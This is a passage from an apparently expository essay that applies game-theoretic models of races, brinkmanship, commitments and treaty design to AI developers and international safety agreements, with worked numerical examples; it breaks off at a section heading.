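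In Polborn's model, the step from one developer to two creates the danger, and further players reduce it. An extra player adds no risk of its own if it is no more reckless than the others, and with more rivals a small gain in strength is less likely to decide who wins. This holds only if victory is not too valuable. Writing v for the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, Polborn's equilibrium condition makes the pressure to loosen restrictions proportional to

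(n − 1)/(n × (n + v))

When the most reckless player values victory at a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe (v = 0.1), this pressure falls by almost two thirds as the number of players rises from two to ten. The pressure is highest with two players only if v is at most 1. When v is 10, for example, it is higher with four players than with two.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tests how much the effect of adding labs depends on how danger is counted. Each lab in the model chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Gan first assumes that total danger at a given speed is the same for any number of labs, so each lab contributes a smaller part of it when there are more labs. Two labs then each use 11 per cent of their computing power for capability research, three use 50 per cent, and four use 95 per cent, the most the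 model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two labs to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan chose the value of a lead so that three labs would use 50 per cent.

If each lab instead poses a fixed danger of its own, adding labs does not necessarily make the others race harder. Competitive pressure is greatest with three labs and falls with more. Total risk still rises with each added lab in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs, because there are more sources of danger.

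The number of competitors may matter less if each can immediately see what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, analyse two firms that can stop developing but never restart. If each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, both will stop before the technology passes a certain point. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms, because each one that stops knows that the rest will see it and that the last firm left will prefer to stop too. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), discussed later with the other experiments, examines how language models behave in a race with more than two companies.

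### Leaders, laggards and what rivals know

Bargaining gives the stronger party more reason to build, but in a race the party that is behind may be the more dangerous one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be the first to use a risky technology. In each period a state can wait and learn more, use a weak version that it understands well, or use a stronger version that is more likely both to win and to cause a shared disaster. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up.

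The result depends on how capable the laggard is and on enmity, meaning how much each side would suffer from the other's victory. If enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard does not cut corners. The race is then safer with a clear leader than with two equals, so helping the laggard catch up can increase risk. If enmity is high and the laggard is close enough to win by cutting corners, it does so, and the danger falls if it catches up.

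Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can raise the total risk, because states then use more powerful versions of the technology. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements reduce the risk, and this point comes earlier when enmity is high.

These findings assume that each side knows how capable the other is. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, learning more about one's rivals tends to make the race more dangerous. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) attribute this to that model's assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In their own model of two competitors, the leader is more likely to win but can still lose. They call a race more decisive the more a small lead improves the chance of winning.

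Making every competitor's capability public has two opposite effects. Competitors that learn they are far apart have less reason to cut corners, while those that learn they are nearly level have more. Emery and colleagues find that openness increases the overall danger only when the race is highly decisive. When luck plays a larger part, openness is often safer than secrecy.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as more of the risk comes from the loser, partly because losers tend to be weaker competitors that take fewer safety precautions. Competitors also spend less on safety when the outcome depends partly on what others spend.

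The bargaining model assumes that each developer knows the others' capacity and therefore what would happen to them if talks failed. Earlier work on arms races, which Emery and colleagues review, drops this assumption. Kydd (2000) finds that states with a reputation for weakness tend to arm in private to get better terms. Meirowitz (2008) finds that states prefer to hide their capabilities for the same reason, even when this makes war more likely. A developer might likewise resist inspections before an agreement if rivals overestimated what it could do.

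### Staying outside the deal

The calculation for n developers assumes that a single refusal ends the talks for everyone. In a deal among many parties, the others might sign anyway, and the developer that refused would benefit from their restraint without limiting itself.

Barrett's 1994 work on self-enforcing treaties starts from the fact that no world government can force a state to join, so a treaty lasts only if membership is in each member's own interest. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) explains that this literature applies two conditions that economists first developed for price-fixing cartels: no member may gain by leaving, and no outsider may gain by joining. Barrett, and separately Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), found that without extra incentives only two or three countries typically sign. Diamantoudi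 and Sartzetakis (2006) found that, with the quadratic payoffs these models often use, at most four sign, however many countries there are.

The example with four developers shows why. Suppose each has built 0.818, expecting all four to sign a deal. The signatories choose the levels of use that are best for them as a group, and any outsider chooses the level that is best for itself. The table gives the payoffs at date 2, without side payments.

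| Developers that sign | Each signatory receives | Each outsider receives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.037 | – |
| 3 | −0.074 | 0.223 |
| 2 | −0.167 | 0.084 |
| None | – | −0.112 |

A developer that leaves the four-party agreement while the other three stay raises its payoff from 0.037 to 0.223. The three that stay stop using their capacity altogether, while the one that left uses two thirds of its own. One of the three would then gain by leaving too, and the last two would do better without an agreement. This example is more pessimistic than Barrett's typical result, because not even two developers would keep to an agreement.

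All four would stay if each believed that leaving would end the whole agreement, because a leaver would then get −0.112 instead of 0.037. But to carry out that threat, the other three would have to give up a deal that gives them −0.074 each and accept −0.112. The threat is hard to believe if each party looks only at the next step, but easier to believe if a would-be leaver expects the others to leave one after another once it has gone. Grabisch and colleagues describe a middle position, in which a country works out who would leave next instead of assuming that the rest will carry on or that everything will collapse.

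The possibility of staying outside also changes the earlier bargaining. A developer that expects the other three to sign without it has a disagreement payoff of 0.223, more than the 0.149 that all four together gain at date 2 from a complete deal. Even the whole gain would not satisfy it, so the others would have to take a loss, which they might accept to avoid a larger one. The developer might also be wrong about what the others would do, and the talks could fail as a result.

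Grabisch and colleagues find that penalizing countries for leaving an agreement can increase the number that stay. They note that Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol and the United States from the Paris Agreement. They also review Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013), who find that when countries differ, large treaties are stable only if they include members that gain much from polluting and suffer little from the damage. Such treaties cut emissions only slightly more than small ones. An AI agreement with many signatories could similarly do little to reduce risk if frontier developers gave up little by joining.

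## Threats of shared disaster and binding commitments

In the bargaining models above, the worst a party can threaten is to carry on without a deal. A party might also threaten a disaster that would hurt everyone, including itself. But its rivals have little reason to believe this threat, because carrying it out would hurt the party far more than giving way.

Nuclear strategists faced this problem during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither could plausibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) called his answer "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state that would never choose nuclear war may still choose a step, such as a limited war, that raises the chance of events getting out of control. The threat is believable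 because the expected harm from the step is small, and it puts pressure on the rival because the danger lasts until one side backs down.

This is brinkmanship in its original sense. Unlike Beccherle and Tirole's brinkmanship effect, it involves a real chance of disaster. The parties face that risk during the dispute itself, and disaster may happen even though both wanted to settle.

Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, model a strong country that demands payments from a weak one by threatening a war that would harm both. Shavell and Spier had found in 2002 that a blackmailer who would lose by carrying out a threat can extract nothing, however long the relationship lasts. Schwarz and Sonin show that the aggressor may instead capture the victim's entire surplus if it can take a visible action that has only a small probability of leading to war.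 The victim pays in a steady stream, because after a single large payment nothing would stop the aggressor from making a new demand.

An AI developer might try something similar by training a system beyond the point where its safety tests are reliable and offering to stop once a rival signs a safety agreement. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, argues that brinkmanship can describe a dispute if both sides see some outcome as worse than giving in and can make that outcome more likely without choosing it outright. AI developers could probably raise the risk in this way, but they disagree about how bad the worst outcome would be. In a nuclear crisis, raising the risk is useful only as pressure, whereas extra training also adds capability, so a rival could not easily tell a threat from ordinary racing.

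### The highest risk worth running

Suppose that a party receives W if its rival yields, C if it concedes and D in a disaster. If it could be sure of winning by running a risk r of disaster, it would expect to receive (1 − r)W + rD. It prefers this to conceding as long as

(1 − r)W + rD ≥ C

Solving for r gives

highest acceptable risk = (W − C)/(W − D)

With W = 10, C = 6 and D = −90, this is 4/100, or 4 per cent. Powell uses the same formula and calls the result a state's resolve. The table shows how it varies.

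| Situation | W | C | D | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 10 | 6 | −90 | 4% |
| Less to lose in a disaster | 10 | 6 | −30 | 10% |
| Conceding costs more | 10 | 2 | −90 | 8% |
| More to win | 14 | 6 | −90 | 7.7% |

A developer that would lose less in a disaster can hold out longer. So can one that would lose more by conceding, for example because its whole business depends on training the agreement would stop. This second advantage can outweigh the first. A party with payoffs of 10 for winning, 2 for conceding and −90 for disaster will accept a risk of up to 8 per cent, while one with payoffs of 10, 6 and −60 will accept only 5.7 per cent, even though the first would suffer more in a disaster. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, likewise rejects the common claim that a threat is credible only if it hurts the opponent more than the party making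 it.

Underestimating the danger can also help a developer. Suppose A believes the risk is only a quarter of its true size. A will hold out until it thinks the risk is 4 per cent, when it is really 16 per cent. At that point A's true expected payoff is −6, compared with 6 from conceding. But A may not have to hold out that long. If B sees the danger correctly, has the same payoffs and knows what A believes, B will realise that it cannot outlast A and will concede at once. A then gets 10 because of its mistake. If both developers make the same mistake, neither has this advantage, and both may accept far more danger than they intend.

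Protection against a disaster can have a similar effect. Powell finds that a national missile defence would make the United States more willing to press its interests in a crisis. Unless the defence was extremely effective, this would probably raise both the risk of a nuclear attack on the country and the risk that a weapon would get through. The result does not depend on overconfidence in the defence. In the example above, a safety measure that halved a developer's loss from a disaster, relative to conceding, would raise the highest risk it would accept from 4 to 7.7 per cent.

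### What the parties know about each other

In Powell's model, there is no crisis if both sides know which of them is more resolute. The less resolute side knows it would eventually have to back down, so it backs down before running any risk. This happens even if neither side knows the other's exact limit. A crisis occurs only when each side thinks it may be the more resolute one.

Powell compares the contest to an auction in which the parties bid with risk. The party willing to accept more risk wins, unless disaster strikes first, but both bear the risk until one drops out. Nalebuff found in 1986 that the total risk does not depend on how fast the danger grows, because the parties give up sooner when it grows faster.

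A party's resolve is the greatest risk it would run for certain victory. In a crisis, parties usually run much less risk than that, because a little more risk only somewhat improves their chance of winning. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent.

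In the main example, suppose A can either concede now or hold out for one more step, which carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, and then concede if B has not yielded. Although that risk is far below A's limit of 4 per cent, holding out is worthwhile only if B has at least a 24 per cent chance of yielding at that step.

In this contest, the more resolute a state seems, the more its rival holds back and the harder the state can push. A developer that expected such a contest could therefore gain by appearing unworried about accidents, for example by taking risks before the talks begin. The expected agreement would then increase the danger even if the risks added nothing to the developer's capability.

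However, in an earlier model with uncertainty on both sides, Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that the more resolute state may lose, and that greater resolve can even lower a state's chance of winning. The formula for the highest acceptable risk therefore shows how far a party would go at most, but does not predict the result.

These models give military strength almost no role. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) adds a trade-off between power and risk, and finds that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* finds that the risk of accidental nuclear escalation may require states to spend either more or less on conventional forces. A shared danger could likewise push AI developers towards a larger or smaller build-up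 before talks.

Some historical evidence suggests that leaders use risk in this way. Powell cites Trachtenberg's study of the Cuban missile crisis, which found that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without either side deciding to start it. They accepted some risk of war and deliberately used it to influence Soviet choices. Powell stresses that such leaders may be very reluctant to raise the risk but still prefer doing so to backing down. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* objects that human emotions can also bring chance into bargaining, in ways that rational models do not account for.

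### Investments that cannot be undone

Leaving something to chance is only one way to make a costly threat believable. In a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) lists four others. A party can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it would lose by backing down, make its victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational.

Investors can bind themselves by making a sunk investment, meaning one whose cost they cannot recover. Fudenberg and Tirole made this point about competing firms in their 1983 work on capital as a commitment. A firm that builds capacity early can discourage a rival from expanding, because the rival knows the capacity will remain.

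Suppose that a data centre costs 4 to build and would earn 2, after running costs, if the talks failed. A threat to build it after failed talks is not believable, because the developer would lose 2. If the developer builds it before the talks, the 4 is already spent, and running the centre is better than leaving it idle. At equal bargaining power, and with no change in the agreed total, the developer gains 1 in the talks from its own better disagreement payoff. It also gains half of whatever its rival would lose because of the data centre if the talks failed. Building the centre is therefore worthwhile only if the rival would lose more than 6.

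The commitment can fail in several ways:

- If the developer hides the data centre, it cannot influence a rival that does not know about it.
- If the developer could resell the chips for 3, it would do that after failed talks instead of running them for 2, and the rival could work this out.
- The rival can also pay the developer to leave the centre idle. The developer still profits from having built it, but it is no longer bound to use it.

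A sunk investment also does not stop its owner from accepting a poor offer, because the owner still gains from any deal that gives it more than its disagreement payoff. To hold out for a particular share, the owner needs some other commitment, such as a public promise that would be embarrassing to break or a law that forbids it to accept less.

### When both sides commit

Committing to a particular share is dangerous because the two sides' commitments may be incompatible. In the first example of A and B, the surplus is 4 and each gets 2. Suppose each can commit beforehand to accepting no less than 3. If only one does so, it gets 3 and the other settles for 1. If both do, the demands add up to 6, the talks fail and neither gets any of the surplus.

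| | B stays flexible | B commits to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A gains 1, B gains 3 |
| A commits to 3 | A gains 3, B gains 1 | Both gain 0 |

If A can see that B has committed, A does best to accept 1. If they choose at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability one half. The talks then fail a quarter of the time, and each side gains 1.5 on average, less than the 2 it would get if neither could commit.

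Torges draws the same distinction for AI developers. When one is clearly ahead and commits first, the other has a reason to go along. A close race is more like simultaneous choice, because each developer may commit before it sees what the other has done. Torges also argues that early talks have an advantage, because developers who do not yet know which terms would favour them have less reason to lock in demands and more reason to look for terms that suit both.

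DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes a wider range of commitments that advanced AI systems might make when they bargain with each other. Before a certain date, each system can bind itself to a bargaining procedure. After that date, each knows the other's procedure, and the procedures determine the systems' demands. If the demands are compatible, the systems divide the resource. If they are incompatible, for example because one system demands 50 per cent and the other 70, each takes its outside option, which could be to walk away or to start a conflict.

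These procedures can be conditional, so a system does not have to choose between a rigid demand and giving in to whoever commits first. It might demand everything if it can prove that its rival would eventually accept, and otherwise settle for no less than half. It can also refuse to learn what its rival has committed to. The rival gains from an aggressive commitment only if the other side finds out and gives way, so this refusal can remove the reason to make one. But if both systems refuse, they may end up with incompatible commitments.

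DiGiovanni does not assume that the systems reach a Nash equilibrium or have accurate beliefs about each other. This is one reason a deal may fail in this model even if both sides would gain from it. The model is an informal sketch that leaves out the choices of the systems' human developers. It also assumes that every commitment is fully credible, though commitments by companies or states rarely are.

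### Obstinacy and hidden investment

A party can also gain by seeming committed when it is not. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, study how this affects investment before a bargain. In their model, a seller can pay to adopt a technology that lowers its production cost, and the buyer cannot see whether it has. The two then bargain over a price. Each has a small chance of being obstinate and never changing its offer, so a flexible party can stick to its price in the hope of seeming obstinate.

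The danger here is too little investment. Suppose the technology costs the seller 2 and saves 3. If the buyer and seller split the saving equally, the seller gets back only 1.5 and is better off not investing, even though the two together would gain 1. This is the hold-up problem. Gul found in 2001 that hiding the investment nearly solves the problem if the buyer can revise its offers frequently. Pei and Vairo show that it returns when both sides can build a reputation for stubbornness, provided the saving is large enough.

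The buyer in their model can offer a price between the two possible production costs. A seller with the old technology would lose money at that price, so it can credibly refuse and demand the whole gain from trade. The buyer accepts that demand only after a delay, since otherwise a seller with the new technology would demand just as much. A seller with the new technology settles for less and loses part of its cost saving. As a result, sellers adopt the technology only some of the time, and a larger saving can make adoption less likely.

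This result differs from the build-up in the climate model because the two investments differ in what they are worth without a deal. A cheaper way of making a product is worth nothing if the sale falls through, while a data centre is still useful. The surplus test holds in both cases. A seller with no prospect of a sale would never adopt the technology, so bargaining raises investment above zero, but it stays below what would be best for the buyer and seller together.

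An AI developer might similarly underinvest in things that are valuable only under an agreement, such as tools for proving that it complies. Pei and Vairo add that when an investment mainly benefits the other side, a party has some reason to make it openly but none to make it secretly. Safety research that would mostly protect a rival may be an example.

### Pledges to hold back

Commitments can support restraint as well as threats. In the first example, each developer nets 0.2 by investing in a better disagreement payoff for itself before the talks. If each had put up a deposit of more than 0.2 that it would forfeit by investing, neither would invest. This arrangement works only if the developers agree to it and someone can detect a breach.

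*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models when developers would accept such a pledge. Two teams race to complete about 100 rounds of development. A team that takes precautions moves at speed 1 and bears a cost of 1 per round, while a team that ignores them avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed s (1.5 in the main results). The teams share a small income in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that ignored the precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

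The outcome without pledges depends on the probability of this disaster:

- Below 1 − 1/s, the teams do best together by taking the risk, and they take it.
- Between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), they would do better together by being safe, but they still tend to take the risk.
- Above 1 − 1/(3s), they tend to choose safety without any rules.

With s = 1.5, the boundaries are 33 and 78 per cent. In this model, intervention is needed only in the middle range. Regulators may not know which range applies, though, because the danger of a new technology is hard to measure before people use it widely.

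Han and colleagues therefore let teams offer each other a pledge to be safe, which takes effect only if both accept. A team can follow one of five strategies.

| Strategy | Offers to pledge? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pledger | Yes | Safe if the other team also pledges, otherwise unsafe |
| Punishing pledger | Yes | The same, but punishes a partner that breaks its pledge |
| Cheater | Yes | Always unsafe |
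| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Safe outsider | No | Always safe |

Punishment slows the team that broke its pledge and, to some extent, the team that punishes it. Han and colleagues model a population of 100 teams that tend to copy strategies earning more than their own, and calculate how often each strategy prevails in the long run.

Open risk-takers dominate when the risk of disaster is low. Punishing pledgers dominate in the lower part of the middle range, and safe outsiders dominate at higher risks. The pledge works in the middle range because neither kind of risk-taker can exploit a punishing pledger. Punishing pledgers also take risks when a rival refuses the pledge, and a team that breaks the pledge loses speed.

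Pledges also reduce two problems that arise when teams simply punish all unsafe behaviour. If punishment is effective and burdens the punisher little, it suppresses risk-taking even where both teams would benefit from taking risks. If it burdens the punisher heavily, much of the unsafe behaviour in the middle range remains. Cheaters can still appear under a pledge when punishment is inefficient, and Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheaters' public reputation as one remedy. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing, although smaller penalties work less well in the middle range.

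The main weakness of the model for frontier AI is that a disaster in it harms only the team that took the risk, which is why a 30 per cent chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If one developer's disaster would harm everyone, a developer that openly refused to pledge would remain a danger to all the others. Pledgers who punished it by taking risks themselves would add to the danger.

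## How the expected terms change behaviour beforehand

The developers in the main example overbuild because they negotiate everything from scratch at date 2 and a large data centre strengthens their bargaining position. Other terms would create other incentives. If a party expects the deal to require the most restraint from whoever would lose least by holding back, it may prepare by increasing what it would lose. A party that already knows its limit, and can't change it by building more, has little reason to prepare.

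### Hold-up before climate talks

Hold-up, which made the seller in Pei and Vairo's model underinvest, also discourages investment in clean technology before climate talks. Buchholz and Konrad showed in 1994 that a country may gain by choosing a technology that makes its emissions expensive to cut, because the others will then ask it to cut less. Harstad (2012, 2016) extended this idea to countries that pollute, invest and negotiate over many years. In *An Integral Transformation Approach to Differential Games*, Boucekkine, Fabbri and colleagues (2025) summarise the mechanism: countries that foresee negotiations underinvest because the others expect a country with better technology to bear more of the joint burden.

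Suppose country A can spend 3.8 on clean power plants. If the talks failed, the plants would save A 4 in fuel and spare country B 2 in pollution damage. Under a treaty, both countries would cut emissions anyway, so the plants would prevent less pollution, and the two countries together would gain only 5 from them instead of 6. The plants therefore reduce the surplus from a treaty by 1.

If A never expected a treaty, it would build the plants, because its gain of 4 exceeds the cost of 3.8. A treaty signed today could require them, because the joint gain of 5 also exceeds the cost. But if A expects to negotiate later with equal bargaining power, it does not build. Building would reduce the surplus from the later agreement by 1, and A would bear half of that loss, so its gain would fall to 3.5, which is less than the cost.

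*The Dynamics of Climate Agreements*, by Harstad, concludes that short-term agreements are worse than none for this reason. The problem arises because treaties usually leave out investment. Harstad's lecture slides *Dynamic Climate Change Games* (2019) note that countries may agree on quotas but not on everything that matters, such as investments.

One remedy is a longer agreement, which lets investors keep their returns for longer before the next talks. Harstad finds that the best length increases with how much one country's technology benefits others, and that a short-term agreement should be stricter. A tight quota makes clean technology more valuable to a country that has to meet it, which partly offsets the fear of the next negotiation.

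### Where safety research differs

A developer that learns to monitor its models cheaply could face the same problem. Its rivals might expect it to accept heavier testing than they do, which would give it less reason to learn cheap monitoring beforehand. However, the analogy with clean technology fails in several ways.

Published safety research helps everyone, so developers have reason to underfund it even if no talks are coming. Hold-up can make this worse, but an agreement that removed hold-up would still leave that underfunding. Some safety work also has a market value that developers keep whatever is negotiated, because customers will pay more for a reliable model.

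Harstad's advice to make short agreements stricter could even backfire for AI, because a tight limit on computing power encourages developers to find algorithms that get more capability out of each chip. Under a tight limit on emissions, countries instead have reason to build wind farms, which are harmless to the climate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. Its draft agreement therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

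### Limits agreed in advance

Suppose the two developers in the main example agree today that each will use its capacity at an intensity of 0.2 at date 2. They leave construction free, and they rule out side payments and any reopening of the terms. Each developer then earns k − k² from building and 0.2k from use, minus 0.02 for the cost of use and 0.04 for the harm:

payoff = 1.2k − k² − 0.06

Each developer gets the most at k = 0.60, where it gets 0.30. The developers build exactly as much as they would under a deal that also covered capacity, because a bigger data centre no longer brings a bigger allowance or a better settlement.

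A developer could still overbuild and walk away from the agreement, leaving both developers without a limit. Its best plan would be to build 0.747, which would give it 0.298 if the other had built 0.60, slightly less than 0.300. If it could break the limit without the other noticing, it would build 0.70, use 0.40 and get 0.320. The result therefore depends on monitoring, which the next section covers.

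The table compares this agreement with other terms that the developers might expect. In each case both developers keep to the terms.

| Expected terms | Capacity of each | Total use | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 0.2 each | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Terms reopened, old limits stay if talks fail | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Terms reopened, no limits if talks fail | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.281 |
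| Total of 0.4, divided by capacity at signing | 0.634 | 0.400 | 0.299 |
| Capacity frozen at 0.70, use negotiated later | 0.700 | 0.467 | 0.292 |
| Pledges that each chooses for itself | 0.744 | 0.620 | 0.277 |

### Renewal and duration

In the example, reopening the terms does no harm if the old limits stay in force until the parties agree on new ones. When capacities are 0.60, the old limits are already the best possible, so a little extra capacity creates no surplus to bargain over. *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* similarly finds that a long-term agreement leads to the best outcome if countries can renegotiate it.

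If the limits lapse when talks fail, the developers return to the original bargaining game and each builds 0.75. Even if one stayed at 0.60, the other would build 0.771 and get 0.317, more than the 0.300 it would get by holding back too. An agreement that expires every five years could therefore lead to a new build-up before each renewal.

Permanent limits have a different weakness, which is that they become less effective as technology improves. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a training run of a given size will in two years match one nine times as large today. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2018) describes a similar trade-off for climate treaties. Once countries have invested in clean technology, they would do better with more ambitious targets, which favours a shorter contract, while hold-up favours a longer one. In Harstad's model, the best length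 does not depend on the number of parties, or on whether they bargain over all targets together or each choose their own. He uses this result to explain why both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement had five-year periods. AI developers could avoid some of the trade-off by agreeing at the start on a formula that tightens the limits as algorithms improve.

Duration can also affect who joins. Battaglini and Harstad, in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, find that hold-up may help sustain a large coalition. If a treaty could cover investment, its members would have no hold-up problem, but most countries would prefer to stay out and benefit from the members' efforts. If it cannot cover investment, only a large coalition will commit to a long agreement. A country that stays out may therefore leave the others with a short agreement that achieves less, which gives it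 a reason to join.

### Current size, baselines and standstills

Parties that agree on a total often need a rule for dividing it. Suppose the developers agree today that total use at date 2 will be 0.4, and that each will get a share in proportion to its capacity when the limits take effect. Each developer can then take some of the other's allowance by building more capacity, so each builds 0.634 instead of 0.60. Neither gains any allowance, because both have increased their capacity by the same amount.

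This is a much smaller increase than under open negotiation, because extra capacity affects only how the total is divided. A looser rule that let each developer use a third of whatever capacity it had at signing would do more harm, because the total would grow with construction and each developer would build 0.643.

The parties can remove this incentive by dividing the total according to capacity at an earlier date. That date must have passed before developers learn that it matters, or they will build up capacity ahead of it. Developers are likely to disagree about the date, because one that has grown quickly will want a recent one. An early date also favours established developers, so newer ones may refuse to sign. Harstad notes that in the Paris Agreement, countries chose the years against which they measured their cuts. The European Union chose 1990 and the United States chose 2005.

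Another option is a standstill, a freeze on building during the talks. In the main example, a freeze at 0.60 secures the whole benefit of making a deal today, and one at 0.70 recovers a little more than half of what the developers would lose by waiting. But announcing a freeze for next year would be risky, because each developer would want to start it with as much capacity as possible.

Beccherle and Tirole recommend limiting early permit sales when a full climate treaty is out of reach, which would be a partial standstill of this kind. A permit already sold gives its buyer a claim to pollute after the treaty begins, so deeper cuts become more expensive. Long contracts for computing power might have a similar effect in AI. If a company had already promised customers several years of frontier training, a limit on that training would force it to break or buy back those contracts. Developers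 could agree early to include a clause that ends such contracts without compensation if a safety agreement takes effect.

### When each party chooses its own limit

Governments sometimes let each party name its own contribution, as in the Paris Agreement. Harstad models this as a game in which all parties pledge at the same time and the agreement takes effect only if everyone accepts the whole set of pledges. If any party refuses, they wait and start again.

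With complete information, each party pledges what it would have done anyway. The parties pledge more if they don't know exactly how much the others will lose from delay, because a slightly smaller pledge might then lead someone to refuse the agreement. Each party therefore gives some weight to the others' payoffs. For typical forms of this uncertainty, that weight is less than half the weight it gives its own payoff, and it is close to zero if there is little uncertainty.

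The last row of the table uses an illustrative weight of 0.4. Compared with never expecting a deal, pledging causes about three quarters of the extra building that a full late deal would cause, but less than half of the cut in use. A weak agreement can therefore lead to most of the extra building with much less of the restraint. Harstad finds that more countries join a weak agreement because membership requires little of them, a benefit that this two-party example leaves out. If enough extra countries join, the total effort can be greater than under a stricter treaty.

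### Sharing the gains

An agreement can also reduce the value of being ahead. One way to do this is the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under this clause, an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large.

Suppose the winner of a race earns 100 and the loser 10, and both have agreed to a clause that requires them to give away half of any profits above 40. The winner gives away 30 and keeps 70, so the difference between winning and losing falls from 90 to 60. If extra chips raise a company's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, they are worth 9 to it without the clause and 6 with it. The clause does not change the chips' value to a company that never expects to earn more than 40, and it does not limit anyone's training.

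If the 30 went to the loser instead of the public, the difference would fall to 30, and the same chips would be worth only 3. Two companies with equal chances would then lose nothing on average by signing, since each would expect 55 with or without the transfer. But a company that knew it would win would lose 30 by signing. This is a reason to sign such terms before anyone knows who will lead, and to make them hard to undo, because the winner will later want to escape them.

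Sharing benefits can attract parties that would gain little from a limit alone. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review recent proposals and consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives. States behind the frontier could get access to AI resources and technology, while leading states might gain a larger world market. Some of these proposals would create a joint international laboratory for the most powerful systems. If each founder's share depended on how many chips it contributed, developers would have a reason to buy more before joining. Equal shares would remove that reason but might discourage the largest chip owners from joining.

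Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager consider trading knowledge for restraint. In the bargaining formula, suppose A leads and sharing its knowledge would lower A's payoff by 1 and raise B's by 3. The exchange adds 2 to their total payoff under the agreement, and with equal bargaining power A gains 1 from having something to share. A larger stock of chips would help A only if the chips produced knowledge that B wanted. Expecting the exchange gives A more reason to stay ahead and B less reason to catch up on its own.

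Sharing better testing methods would make both developers safer, but sharing knowledge of how to train stronger models could make B more dangerous if it later left the agreement.

### What the draft superintelligence agreement would reward

We can test actual proposals the same way, by asking how much a developer would gain from owning more chips or a stronger model on the day of signing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is detailed enough to answer this fairly fully. Its proposed agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. These limits are the same for everyone, so owning more chips would not give a developer a larger training allowance.

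Chips would still be valuable under the agreement because owners could keep them in monitored facilities and use them to run existing models. The agreement's governing council could also limit the production of new chips, which would make existing ones scarcer. If new chips then went mainly to owners replacing old ones, a large owner would keep its share of the total. Governments might buy some chips to bring them under monitoring, and according to the draft, the United States would have to pay appropriate compensation for any private property it seized. A company that expected a fair price for its chips would risk little by buying too many.

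A strong model could be worth even more, because its owner could keep running it while the agreement prevented others from training a new one on the same scale. The draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The agreement might last for decades and could extend that lead for as long. A developer that expected these terms would therefore have a strong reason to finish its largest training run before they took effect.

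The draft includes some checks on this incentive. If inspectors could not tell whether chips were being used for something prohibited, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft also notes that a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running would require controls on use as well as on training. A developer that went too far could therefore end up with a model it could not run, although it might not know beforehand where the limit was.

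The council would start with the United States and China, each with a veto. Other states would negotiate for seats based on their position at the time, so a state that wanted a seat would have a reason to build up its AI industry first.

The terms on duration discourage a build-up. The agreement has no end date, and changing it requires every council member's consent, so the old terms would stay in force if new talks failed. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. In the two-developer example, the best payoff from overbuilding and then leaving is 0.298. It would fall to at most 0.21 if the developer lost all its capacity on leaving, even if its departure freed the other developer from its limits. The exit terms only provide this protection if the other members can enforce them.

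An appendix to the draft outlines a hypothetical path to the agreement that begins with declarations and exchanges of information and adds training limits only at a later stage. This may be the only politically possible order, but it leaves developers free to build during the early stages. States could reduce this problem by using the first declarations of computing capacity as a baseline, provided they could check them. Without checks, a state that expected this would have a reason to overstate what it owned.

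### What Plan A and a conditional treaty would reward

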